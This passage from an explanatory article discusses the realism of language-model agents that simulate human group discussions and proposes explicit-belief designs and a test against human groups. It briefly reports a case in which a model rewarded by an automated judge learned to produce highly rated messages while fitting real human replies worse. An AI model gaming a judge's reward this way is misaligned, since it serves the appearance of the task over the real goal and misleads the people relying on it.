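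The training goal matters too. Kang and colleagues cite research in which developers rewarded a model for messages that an automated judge rated highly. The model learned to write such messages, but it assigned a lower probability to real human replies than before. A model trained to pass as human could have the same problem, because a judge that rates one message at a time can't detect that a thousand agents would all write the same one.

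Developers have started to build models specifically for simulating people. One is Persimmon, which the company humans& released in an early version in September 2026. Roytburg and Ippolito want to add it to their mixed networks. That would show whether its personas matter more than an assistant model's, but only a comparison with human groups could show whether its agents interact like people.

### Agents with explicit beliefs

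Researchers can also store an agent's beliefs outside the language model, for example as a number from −1 to +1. The program changes the number according to a rule, and the model only reads and writes the messages. This would restore a setting for how strongly one member influences another, which Zeng and colleagues said language model agents lack. Researchers could estimate that setting from human discussions instead of leaving it to the model.

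Two experiments described earlier tested parts of this idea on groups. In Fadel and colleagues' order-balanced debate, the program accepted or rejected changes of stance, and this preserved more variety than their other two prompt strategies. In *Bias Cascade*, simple rules written by GLM-5.3 reproduced more of the human results than the model did when it played the participants itself. But the first experiment had no human groups for comparison, and the second replaced the language models with rules, so neither shows that explicit beliefs make conversations between language models realistic.

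The model can still influence the beliefs through its wording. Suppose everybody in a group holds the belief +1, but the model writes so cautiously that readers take each message to express only 80 per cent of the writer's actual belief. In each round, every agent moves halfway from its own belief to the belief it reads:

new belief = b + 0.5 × (0.8b − b) = 0.9b

After ten rounds, the group is at 0.9¹⁰, or about +0.35. Nobody disagreed at the start, and the rule for changing beliefs does not move them towards the middle, so the drift comes entirely from the prose. Researchers who use explicit beliefs would need to check that readers can recover each belief accurately from the text.

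If the rule determines how much people influence each other, the simulation can't provide independent evidence about that influence. It could still help with other questions, such as which arguments people will use, but its main result would depend on the kind of model that language models were supposed to replace.

### A test for any repair

If a test measures only convergence, a fix can appear to work just because it makes agents ignore the discussion. In DEBATE, agents that never changed their minds would have matched the average convergence of people's private ratings more closely than the untuned Llama agents did.

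A better test would start with human groups whose opinions researchers measured before and after a discussion, on topics not used in the repair. The repaired agents would have to match how the average opinion and the spread of opinions changed, and which members changed their opinions. Researchers would then rotate the base models across the personas, as Roytburg and Ippolito did. The final opinions should depend on the personas about as much as people's opinions depend on who they are, and hardly at all on the model.

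The agents and the people would also go through the same rounds alone. Fadel and colleagues' agents lost 44 per cent of their variance when alone and 70 to 86 per cent in conversation. A repair could correct the loss in conversation by making agents resist their neighbours more than people do, without correcting the drift that occurs when they are alone. Such a group might look realistic until the discussion became shorter or the members heard from fewer people.

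The last part of the test is therefore to change the discussion. Half of the human groups might talk all together and the other half in pairs. Researchers would use the agents to predict how much this changes the outcome before anyone has seen the human results. The test needs many people. With 200 groups in each half and agreement rates near 50 per cent, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Researchers should choose a change they expect to affect people strongly, because agents that never change their answers would pass any test in which the change barely affects the human groups.
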